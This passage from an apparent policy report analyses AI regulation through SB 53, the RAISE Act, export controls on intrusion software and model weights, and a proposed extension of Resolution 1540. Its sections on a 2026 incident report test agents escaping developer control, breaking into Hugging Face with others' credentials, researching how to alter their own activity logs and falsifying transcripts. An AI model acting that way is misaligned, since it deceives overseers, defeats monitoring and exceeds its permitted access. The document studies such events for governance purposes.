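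The term "mass effect" solves the problem of description, but it makes the category too wide. NotPetya, the Russian malware of 2017, would qualify, but so might a rumour that caused a run on the banks. A ban on possession would be even harder to write, because security companies keep attack software to test their customers' defences.

### The thresholds in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It does not try to define a weapon. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to a single incident that does one of two things:

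- kills or seriously injures more than 50 people;
- causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

The casualty threshold is low by the standards of weapons of mass destruction. It is lower than the expected death toll from one sarin-filled missile, and under SB 53, serious injuries count toward it as well as deaths.

Besides reaching that total, the harm must result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The act covers only "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It excludes lawful activities of the federal government, so an American military swarm would be exempt even if a frontier model controlled it.

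New York's RAISE Act now uses the same figures (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The original version set the threshold at 100 people (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The penalties in the table come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

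| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same |
| "Large" developer | More than $500 million in revenue the year before | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

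Most of SB 53's duties apply before anything goes wrong. A large developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. The plan must cover risks from models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send the state summaries of its assessments of these internal risks, normally every three months. All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report "critical safety incidents". If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

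Unlike the biological and chemical weapons conventions, SB 53 does not ban any technology. A developer that finds a catastrophic risk in its model may keep the model as long as it follows its own plan and reports honestly.

### Why the break-in was not reportable

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A cyberattack by agents that have escaped their developer's control is the kind of conduct the law describes, but this one did too little harm to require a report.

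*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and that the New York law and a similar one in Illinois use the same list. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

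The two lawyers thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody had yet reported that the agents tried to hide their actions. They wrote in July, and Snow also spoke before METR published its findings on 26 August. METR found that agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own activity, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages. The case that the agents deceived OpenAI is therefore stronger than it looked at the time. The test measured hacking ability and was not designed to provoke deception, so that condition is arguably met too.

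The remaining question is whether the incident showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubted that it did, because a break-in with no injuries and limited costs is far less serious than a mass-casualty event. Someone could answer that hundreds of agents working together against an outside company is exactly the kind of warning sign that companies should have to report. The law's wording allows either view, and the company judges first, even though it has an obvious interest in deciding that it doesn't have to report.

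Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or expose security failures, whether or not anyone is hurt. The emergency office argued for a narrower rule when it told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. But the existing reports need little more than a date and a short description, so filing more of them would take little work.

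### What California's lawsuit alleges

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which do not require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored warnings and misled the public about its safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint.

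OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also pointed to the detailed reports that OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

OpenAI's own report gives some support to the claim that the break-in was foreseeable. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity by agents in an earlier run of the same test, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. By 4 July, the agents' activity had taken down an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. An attack on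 an outside company was harder to predict, although agents in an unrelated test in May had already used other people's Hugging Face credentials.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. It also wants any profits from the alleged violations and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted, for example, misleading statements, the total could be much larger. The orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

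### Strengths and gaps of counting total harm

A threshold based on total harm handles attacks by many agents better than the 1948 definition does, because nobody needs to decide whether the weapon was an agent, the weights or the run. If 10,000 agents each did $200,000 of damage in one attack, the total would be $2 billion, and SB 53 would treat the attack the same as one in which a single agent did all the damage.

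But the law covers few of the cases in which large numbers or cheap weapons have caused concern:

| Case | Harm | Above the threshold? | Would SB 53 cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | No deaths, limited costs | No | Right kind of conduct, but too little harm |
| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion | Yes | No, because no frontier model was involved |
| Drone attack in Homs, 2023 | 89 dead | Yes | No, for the same reason |
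| Swarm of 10,000 autonomous drones | 1,000 dead (assumed) | Yes | Only if a frontier model materially contributed |

The law probably would not cover the swarm, because software that recognises people and steers a small drone can be trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53's preamble says that models from smaller companies may become dangerous later and that further legislation may then be needed. From January 2027, a state agency must review the definitions every year.

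The harm must also come from a "single incident", which raises the problem of units again. Twenty break-ins that each cost $100 million would add up to $2 billion, but whether they counted would depend on whether a court treated them as one incident or twenty. Similarly, a state could describe one large swarm as several small ones.

SB 53 also places its duties only on the companies that train the largest models. This makes enforcement practical, since there are few such companies and they have offices, revenue and reputations to protect. Someone who stole a model's weights, or downloaded an open-weight model and ran thousands of agents, would have none of these duties. Criminal laws would apply to an attack, but usually after the harm is done.

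Prevention under SB 53 therefore relies on developers' forecasts. Each large developer sets its own thresholds for when a model could pose a catastrophic risk and assesses its models against them. People can easily misjudge such a risk even when they can see the evidence, as the staff who let OpenAI's test continue in June did.

California is moving towards rules that depend less on prediction. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draft new safety rules that included a "kill switch" for AI models (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He had vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have required a kill switch and yearly outside audits. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the July attack. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to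 toughen the AI law it once fought*). Kill switch and audit requirements would apply regardless of how much harm a model had already done, so a company would not have to predict 50 casualties before acting.

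## Export controls on intrusion software and on AI model weights

SB 53 does little about people who obtain a copy of another company's AI model. The usual legal tool for that problem is export controls, which require a seller to get a government licence before sending a listed item abroad. Paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 already requires every state to have them for goods related to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Governments have tried to apply the same tool to hacking software and AI model weights, which cost almost nothing to copy. The control on hacking software, agreed in 2013, became workable only after governments rewrote it to depend on the purpose of an export. The United States never enforced its 2025 control on weights and deleted it in November 2026, a month after China proposed controls of its own.

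### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that keep common lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods and promise to control exports of the listed items. It dates from 1996 and is not a treaty. Members change the lists by consensus every December, then write the changes into their own laws. In 2013 it had 41 members, including the United States and Russia but not China or Israel.

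That December the members added tools for "intrusion software". According to SecurityWeek, they were targeting companies such as FinFisher and Hacking Team, which sold spyware to governments. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab had found that spyware sent to activists in Bahrain and journalists in Morocco came from the two firms.

To count as intrusion software, a program must be designed or modified to escape detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either take or change data, or alter how another program runs to make that program carry out instructions from outside. The definition exempts debuggers and a few other ordinary tools.

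The members did not put intrusion software itself on the list. A presentation by the Wassenaar Arrangement explains that every instance is different, and that any infected computer could become an export violation, for example when its owner took it abroad. They instead listed three things around it:

- systems and equipment for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software;
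- software that does the same jobs;
- technology, meaning technical know-how, for developing intrusion software.

The third item undid much of this caution. Only a few firms make the control panels police use to run spyware on suspects' phones, but thousands of security researchers know how to get past a computer's defences. Just Security warned early on that governments would struggle to write rules that covered FinFisher's products but not automatic updaters or information about security flaws.

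### Why the American draft alarmed security researchers

The European Union put the control into force at the end of 2014. The US Commerce Department proposed its own version in May 2015, in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The proposal would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions outside government work. The department said the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It also intended to refuse most licences for products that could use zero-day flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about.

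Suppose a researcher in Texas found a flaw in a German company's router and wrote a short program to prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Emailing the program and an explanation to the company could have required a licence. The department estimated that each application would take 58 minutes to fill in, but the review could take weeks, leaving the router open to attack.

American export rules do not cover published technology, so posting the same material on a public website would have needed no licence. The draft would have made it easier to reveal the flaw to everyone, including criminals, than to report it privately to the company that could fix it.

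Colleagues in the same office could also have needed licences. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country. If a security team in California included an engineer from India, the team might have needed a licence to discuss its work with that engineer.

The department received 264 comments. Google said it might have to request thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that Symantec, FireEye and other security companies also objected to the Wassenaar definition itself, because their products "hook" into other programs and change those programs' code to protect them.

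### What repaired the control

In 2016 the American government announced that it would not put the 2013 control into effect. It also said it would ask the other members to delete the control, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute. The other members kept it but agreed in December 2017 to narrow it. The technology controls no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", according to The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017). The first exemption covers reporting a flaw to people who can fix it, so the researcher in Texas could now email the router company freely. The second covers exchanging information to deal with an attack.

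The Commerce Department put the narrowed control into American law with a rule that was published in October 2021 and took effect in March 2022. Exporting the listed tools requires a licence, but a broad exception lets companies send most of them to most countries without applying for one. The exception does not cover most government customers in countries such as China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. It also does not cover private customers in a smaller group of countries, including China and Russia, unless they are fixing flaws, are responding to an attack or belong to one of a few other favoured groups. Exporters may not use the exception if they have reason to know that the customer will use the tool to break into a computer without its owner's permission.

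These changes based the controls on who would receive a program and why, rather than on what the program does. Microsoft objected that companies would have to find out whether a foreign researcher was working for a government before sharing details of a flaw.

The control has had some effect on the companies it targeted. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But a licence system also lets governments approve sales they favour. Israel, which is outside the arrangement, licensed exports of the NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists.

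Licences could not prevent copying either. In July 2015 intruders stole and published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's files, including source code and zero-day flaws. Criminals were using some of those flaws within days.

### The American rule on model weights

The United States tried to control AI models directly in the last week of the Biden administration. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes a new control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not release the weights. The bureau set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training, which California later used in SB 53.

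Open-weight models were exempt, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. The bureau also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there was little point in controlling them when anyone could download a better one. But the open-weight exemption meant that a developer could escape the control by publishing its model's weights for anyone in the world to download.

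For closed models above the threshold, an exporter needed a licence to send the weights anywhere in the world, and the bureau expected to refuse most applications. Companies could receive weights more easily if they were based in one of a short list of lower-risk places, which included Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan (ArentFox Schiff, *The Parting Blow*). The rule also covered some weights produced abroad, through a provision that extends American export law to foreign products made with American technology.

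The rule was published on 15 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule, according to Pillsbury. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it and confirmed that it had never been enforced.

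The withdrawal is only weak evidence that controls on weights cannot work. Most of the protests from chip companies and foreign governments concerned another part of the rule, which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Nobody found out whether the controls on weights would have worked.

### Why a computing threshold ages

The threshold looked doubtful within a week for a different reason. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which used 37 billion of its parameters (learned numbers) for each token, or piece of text, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

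6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The further training that turned V3 into R1 added little to this. The total was about a thirtieth of the American threshold, so the rule would not have covered R1 even if DeepSeek had been an American company that kept the weights secret.

Thresholds become outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language model performance was halving about every eight months. The table assumes that this pace has continued and will continue. It also assumes an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

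| Date | Operations needed to match a 10^26 model of January 2025 | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10^26 | $139 million |
| December 2026 | 1.4 × 10^25 | $19 million |
| January 2030 | 5.5 × 10^23 | $770,000 |

The estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which puts the figure for December 2026 between 4 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations. Even at the higher figure, a developer could now match the weakest model the rule covered with less than a third of the threshold. Cheaper chips would lower the costs further. Some recent models also gain much of their ability by working longer on each question, which a count of training operations leaves out.

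A fixed compute threshold, like those in the bureau's rule and SB 53, becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. As companies spend more on training, ordinary commercial models pass 10^26 operations, while equally capable models trained more efficiently stay below it. The bureau's exemption for models weaker than the best open-weight one would have eased the first problem but not the second. Lowering the threshold every year would catch more of the efficient models, but also a growing number of harmless ones.

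### What US law controls now

The November 2026 rule deleted the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No US export control list now specifically names weights. General export law still covers unpublished weights, so a company needs a licence to send them to a sanctioned country such as North Korea or to knowingly supply them to a foreign weapons programme. Export law does not cover published weights.

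The government can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic such a letter on 12 June 2026, requiring it to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented and notes that it applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from all users, including Americans. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

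The head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, later told lawmakers that the letter was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, according to S&P Global. The letter's legal basis is less clear. One question, raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer. The weights stay in the data centre, and the Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that renting out computing power is a service, not an export. As with the 2015 draft on intrusion software, the widest disruption came from treating contact with a foreigner as an export.

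The strictest American export controls are on chips. Companies need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and many other countries. In November the government added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it fears that dealers will pass the chips on. The new rule also covers chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each.

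On the assumptions in the table, 760 H100s running for a year would perform about 10^25 operations, so the chip rule covers customers whose computing power falls far short of what they would have needed to reach the old threshold for weights in a year. The chip rule will also become outdated, because the same 760 chips can train a better model each year, but it starts at a lower level of computing power, and a data centre's owner can count chips.

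### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of exports that are banned or require permission. Of these, 23 concern AI, and most of the rest concern solar power, so the list is partly meant to protect Chinese industry. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, says the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or central government work.

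The commerce ministry said the controls were partly intended to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software on its own. But it said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, as would access through websites, apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another over the internet. A foreign customer could therefore use a restricted model on its Chinese developer's service, but the developer would need permission to install it on the customer's servers.

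This distinction suits systems that cause harm by running as many copies, because a developer can cap the number of agents only on its own service. The exemption still lets the developer choose the cap, and the developer earns more by selling more access.

New open-source exports would still need a simplified licence, despite the exemption for public technology. Companies also had to register some transfers from the day the ministries published the draft. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with state television, which reported that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. China would thus have a say before a model's first publication, a stage that the American rule did not regulate.

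| | US rule of January 2025 (now deleted) | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the item is defined | Weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more | 23 described AI technologies, some of them defined by their data or their users |
| Are published copies exempt? | Yes, and a developer could publish without a licence | Yes, but the developer would need permission for a new release |
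| Who needs a licence | Anyone sending the weights abroad, with easier terms for companies from favoured countries | Anyone transferring restricted technology or installing it on servers abroad, but not a company selling online access |
| How a breach would be noticed | Cloud companies would look out for suspicious customers; otherwise through a leak or a tip | Officials could compare public releases and foreign contracts with their records; otherwise through a leak or a tip |

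Both sets of export controls are weakest at detecting violations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* lists as a warning sign for cloud companies any customer based in certain countries who wants help training a model above the threshold. This might reveal a training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but it would not reveal someone copying a finished model's weights. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. People noticed because the copy was public, but Meta might never have known if a spy had taken the weights instead.

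### Where controls held

Export lists usually describe an item by its technical features, so officials do not have to judge anyone's intentions. This works for a centrifuge built to enrich uranium, because few other machines share its features. *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (2015), by the computer scientist Sergey Bratus, argues that this approach fails for software because attackers and defenders use the same techniques, which makes intrusion software hard to define. The changes made in 2017 and 2021 support this view, since they worked by making purpose a criterion again.

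The most practical parts of China's draft are probably those that describe a use or a source of data, such as agents built for national defence, since the developer of such an agent knows who ordered it. A control on AI able to write malicious software would be much harder to apply, because a good general-purpose programming model can also write it.

Chip controls have lasted since 2022 because a few companies make the most advanced chips and each chip has to be physically shipped to its buyer. They stayed in force while the control on weights lapsed. Greenberg Traurig reports that the bureau confirmed in May 2026 that the chip controls also apply to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Governments can also loosen the controls for commercial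 or diplomatic reasons, as the United States did in January 2026 when it eased its review of some chip exports to China.

Two controls on software, one of them never enforced, are a small sample, but they suggest that governments should restrict exports based on their intended use, or control the chips, rather than list a general technique. Nicolini concludes much the same from the academic literature, which treats export controls as "necessary but insufficient" for AI. Restrictions based on intended use work only if somebody checks the recipient, and nobody asks people who download an open-weight model how they plan to use it.

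## Extending Resolution 1540 to scalable AI, provision by provision

Export controls apply when somebody sends an item abroad, but Resolution 1540 also obliges every state to punish people for making or possessing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons at home. Some researchers want the Security Council to do something similar for AI. Parts of the resolution would work for armed swarms. Applying its ban on private possession to AI models, however, would mean licensing much of the software industry, and each government could make its licensing rules as strict or as weak as it liked.

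### What the proposals ask for

Punzi makes the broadest claim, that generative AI (AI that produces text, images and sound) might itself become a weapon of mass destruction. The harm Punzi describes is mainly political, such as convincing fakes and extremist propaganda that could subvert a democracy. This harm is real, but it is much less destructive than nerve gas, and a ban on possessing software that can forge a picture would cover many phones. Punzi makes a more modest recommendation, that the resolution cover AI's effect on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, with guidelines for carrying this out.

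Nicolini, who does not equate AI with weapons of mass destruction, sets out two options. The Council could amend Resolution 1540 by adding AI, autonomous systems, machine-learning algorithms and "cyber-AI tools" to its definitions. Or it could pass a separate resolution on emerging technologies, which would also require states to control access to cloud computers used to train AI. Nicolini thinks an amendment would avoid the political difficulty of drafting a new resolution, but the Council can amend a resolution only by adopting another, which needs the same votes. The list of additions is far too wide. Spam filters use machine-learning algorithms, so under the resolution's present wording an email company would need a government's authority to run a spam filter.

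Russell worries about a narrower danger, that armed groups could convert very large numbers of civilian drones into weapons. He argued in 2022 that nobody can stop the software from spreading, so governments have to control the aircraft. He wants drone makers to check who their customers are, program drones to stay out of certain areas and build in hardware kill switches. Intelligence services would look for anyone stockpiling parts or setting up an assembly line. Arms makers would not connect a piloted drone's processor to its firing circuit, which would make it much harder to turn the drone into an autonomous weapon by changing its software. Russell's precedents include American limits on how much uranium a person may buy.

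Other proposals focus on chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would restrict non-participating states' access to the most advanced AI chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) calls for talks on an inspection system modelled on the IAEA's, in which routine logs from computing hardware would serve the same purpose as nuclear plants' uranium accounts. Neither scheme requires classifying an AI model as a weapon of mass destruction. The political case for such schemes is that rivals can share an interest in keeping dangerous technology from terrorists, as the United States and Russia did with loose nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

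### Two illustrative definitions

Neither Punzi nor Nicolini offers wording that a parliament could enact. The two definitions below are only illustrations, and no government has proposed them.

- **Armed autonomous swarm (illustrative):** 100 or more armed unmanned vehicles, held by one person or group, that can select and attack targets without further human action once somebody activates them.
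- **High-capability AI model (illustrative):** the weights of an AI model that, in a government test with its safeguards switched off, takes over a simulated company network without human help in at least one of ten attempts.

Unlike Kallenborn's, the swarm definition doesn't require the drones to communicate with one another, because drones that search for targets separately can kill just as many people. The model definition uses a test of ability because a threshold based on computing power goes out of date.

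Governments already run tests of this kind. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. The simulated network task had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The illustrative definition would therefore cover a model that anyone with enough computers can already run.

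A higher threshold, such as five successes in ten, would leave out Kimi K3 and cover the best closed models, but only until somebody released a better open one. Ten attempts are also too few. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of at least one success in ten, and a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of none. Governments could run more attempts cheaply. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British estimate of about £65 for one full attempt at a similar test, so 200 attempts would cost about £13,000.

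Changes made after the test are harder to deal with. Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a user can retrain a general model for a special purpose with far less data and computing power than its developer needed. A file that failed the test in January could pass it in June because a stranger had improved it. Everyone with a copy of the improved version would then possess a forbidden item.

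### What each duty would require

Suppose that the Council added both definitions to the resolution's list of weapons and left everything else as it is. The work would fall to these bodies:

| Duty | Armed autonomous swarms | High-capability AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Give no support (paragraph 1) | Defence ministries and intelligence services stop supplying armed groups | Science ministries stop funding unauthorised developers or lending them computers |
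| Criminal law (paragraph 2) | Parliaments ban unauthorised making and possession, and police enforce the ban | Parliaments ban unauthorised training, possession and use, and police enforce the ban |
| Accounting (paragraph 3a) | Armies and manufacturers number and count every armed drone | Developers record every copy and everyone who can reach it |
| Physical protection (paragraph 3b) | Depots guard the drones and keep explosives separate | Data centres guard their servers and vet staff |
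| Borders and trafficking (paragraph 3c) | Customs officers search cargo, and police pursue brokers | Cybercrime police look for illegal transfers and the websites that host them |
| Exports (paragraph 3d) | Licensing officials check foreign buyers | Licensing officials check everyone abroad who would receive the weights |
| Reporting (paragraph 4) | Foreign ministries describe these measures to the 1540 Committee | The same, with help from a body that can test models |

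The ban on support would be most useful against swarms, because states usually back the armed groups with the most capable drones. A state could evade the ban by sending 99 drones at a time, or by sending piloted drones first and the autonomous software later. It could also claim that the recipients act for a government. Russell and Nicolini both describe the users of the Kargu-2 in Libya as non-State actors, but fighters acting under the authority of Libya's recognised government would fall outside the resolution.

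Accounting works for drones in a depot but poorly during a war, because a soldier who has sold a drone can report that it exploded on the battlefield, and nobody can check. Even a small error rate is dangerous when there are so many drones. If Ukraine's yearly output of 10 million drones were all armed and autonomous, and the army lost track of 1 percent, the missing 100,000 would be enough for 1,000 swarms of the minimum size.

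An inventory would not reveal the theft of model weights, because copying them leaves the originals in place. A company could instead monitor the data leaving its network. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each makes a file of 2.8 terabytes. Sending that file takes about six hours at one gigabit per second. If the company limits its outgoing connection to 10 megabits per second, it takes 26 days, which gives staff much longer to notice. This protects a secret model from remote theft, but not from an employee who copies the weights onto a hard drive.

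Physical protection would face a similar limit. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), AI companies' security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. Resolution 1540 is mainly about terrorists and smugglers, so security that a foreign intelligence service could defeat might still serve the resolution's purpose. But a state that steals a model can leak it or pass it on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests building models that run only on particular hardware, so that a leaked copy would be of little use to most people. Open-weight developers could not do this without defeating the purpose of publishing their models.

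Customs officers can find a crate of armed drones, but drone parts such as motors, cameras and batteries look like any other electronics. Officers are very unlikely to intercept model weights, which can cross a border over the internet or on a disk. Enforcement of the duty to stop trafficking would therefore shift toward websites that host models, such as Hugging Face. A site that gives the public a forbidden file would, in the resolution's terms, be transferring a weapon.

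Export officials normally consider the item, its destination, its stated use and the buyer. Kim argues that AI weakens the first three checks because the software is hard to define, buyers can rent computers abroad without importing anything, and they can retrain a civilian model for military use. Officials would then have to judge people and companies, and they would judge those from rival countries most harshly. Kim fears that this could turn a resolution about non-State actors into one about unfriendly states. If a developer has published the model's weights, officials have no buyer to check.

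Reporting is the easiest duty, since paragraph 4 only calls on states to describe the steps they have taken or plan to take. Armies would not have to reveal how many drones they own. But the committee would learn little about AI models from governments that have nobody able to test them.

### A drone maker, an AI company and a student

Paragraph 2 requires laws that forbid "any non-State actor to manufacture, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use" the listed weapons (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). A person is a non-State actor if they lack a state's lawful authority for the activity. This wording would produce reasonable results for a drone maker but strange ones for the other two.

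The drone maker builds armed autonomous drones for its country's army under a government licence, so it acts with the state's authority and the ban doesn't apply, even if it builds a million drones. An employee who steals 100 of them has no such authority and commits a crime. Volunteers who assemble drones for a front-line brigade also commit a crime, unless their government has approved the work. States already license arms manufacturers, so little would change.

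The ban would be less effective against someone who starts with civilian drones. Russell mentions aerial displays that use more than 3,000 of them. A company that runs such displays would not break the ban, because its drones carry no weapons. A buyer who plans to arm them might be guilty of an attempt, but the police would have to prove the plan before the buyer had fitted any explosives.

Suppose a company trains a model and publishes its weights. It can't be sure what the model can do until training ends, so it might "develop" a forbidden item without meaning to. A careful company would ask for authority before it began training. It would also need permission to publish, since publication transfers the weights to anyone who wants them. But that permission would not authorise anyone else to possess them. The government would have to either refuse publication or authorise everybody, which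 would leave no ban.

A student in another country downloads the model for a thesis. If the student's government has not authorized this, the student has acquired and now possesses a listed weapon, much like someone who keeps a sarin shell at home. The purpose makes no difference, because paragraph 2 is not limited to terrorism.

The student probably can't run the file at home. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding a 2.8-terabyte model in memory would take 35 of them. Renting 40 at $2 an hour each would cost about $80 an hour, or perhaps half that if somebody had compressed the weights. Under paragraph 2, possessing the file would be a crime even if the student never ran it. A fellow student who only sent questions to the same model through a website could also need authority, because the paragraph also lists "use".

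The definition of non-State actor causes few problems for NBC weapons because hardly anyone outside government has a good reason to possess them. Private companies, however, develop most AI and sell it to the public. Developers, hosting sites, cloud companies and users would all need some government's authority, so the ban would work as a worldwide licensing system.

Extended to AI, the resolution would set no common standard for authorisation. Each government would decide whom to authorise and could pass a one-sentence law authorising everyone in the country. Paragraph 2 calls for "appropriate effective laws", so other states could object that such a law was neither appropriate nor effective, but the resolution contains no test for settling the dispute. The definition of a non-State actor also refers to the authority of *any* state, so a company could argue that a licence from the most permissive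 government exempted it from the ban everywhere. Other countries could still restrict the company under their own laws, but on that reading the resolution would not oblige them to.

### What would break

The ban would affect open-weight release first. A government that enforced it seriously could hardly allow open release of any model above the threshold, and universities would lose the models they can take apart and study. Poorer countries would lose them too, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as a partial safeguard for states that cannot build their own and might lose access to American ones. They also note that the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and had largely given up by 2000, because the knowledge had spread through academic papers and free software.

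*The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that closing access to open models, on its own, moves the danger to places that are harder to see and govern. That may be true, but it doesn't make release harmless. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot AI can't withdraw the copies people already have. There is a serious case for keeping some future models unpublished, but Paragraph 2 is a poor way to do it because it punishes the people who download a model as well as the company that releases it.

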